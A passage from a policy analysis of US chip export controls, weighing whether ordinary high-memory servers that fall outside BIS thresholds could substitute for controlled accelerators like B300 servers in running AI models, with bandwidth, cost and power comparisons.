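The chip rules were written for other purposes, so it would be unfair to call them a failure for missing that server. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its December 2024 controls by the risks of China's use of advanced computing, supercomputers and chip manufacturing, and the diffusion rule was aimed at large clusters of chips. Defenders of the controls can argue that the rules are meant to limit how much AI a rival state can train and run, and that a few private copies make no difference to that.

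At large scale, hardware outside the export controls is a poor substitute for the accelerators they cover. A server with eight B300s can read its memory about 52 times as fast as the ordinary server, so a country would need 520,000 ordinary servers to match the memory bandwidth of 10,000 B300 servers. At the price estimated earlier, the memory alone would cost about $14 billion. The processors would draw about 330 MW, compared with 140 MW for the B300 servers, and would still be far slower with long prompts.

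Critics can argue that running models matters more now than when BIS wrote the thresholds. A model trained on controlled chips can spread to machines outside those controls, and reasoning lets people get better answers from hardware they already own. This objection is strongest for harms that need only a few answers or a single agent working slowly, and weaker for a national AI industry, which has to serve millions of people and train the next model.

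A lower TPP threshold would not answer the critics, because the ordinary server's processors have about the same TPP as the chip in a Mac. BIS would have to control memory capacity instead, which would also cover database servers, as a memory-based register would.
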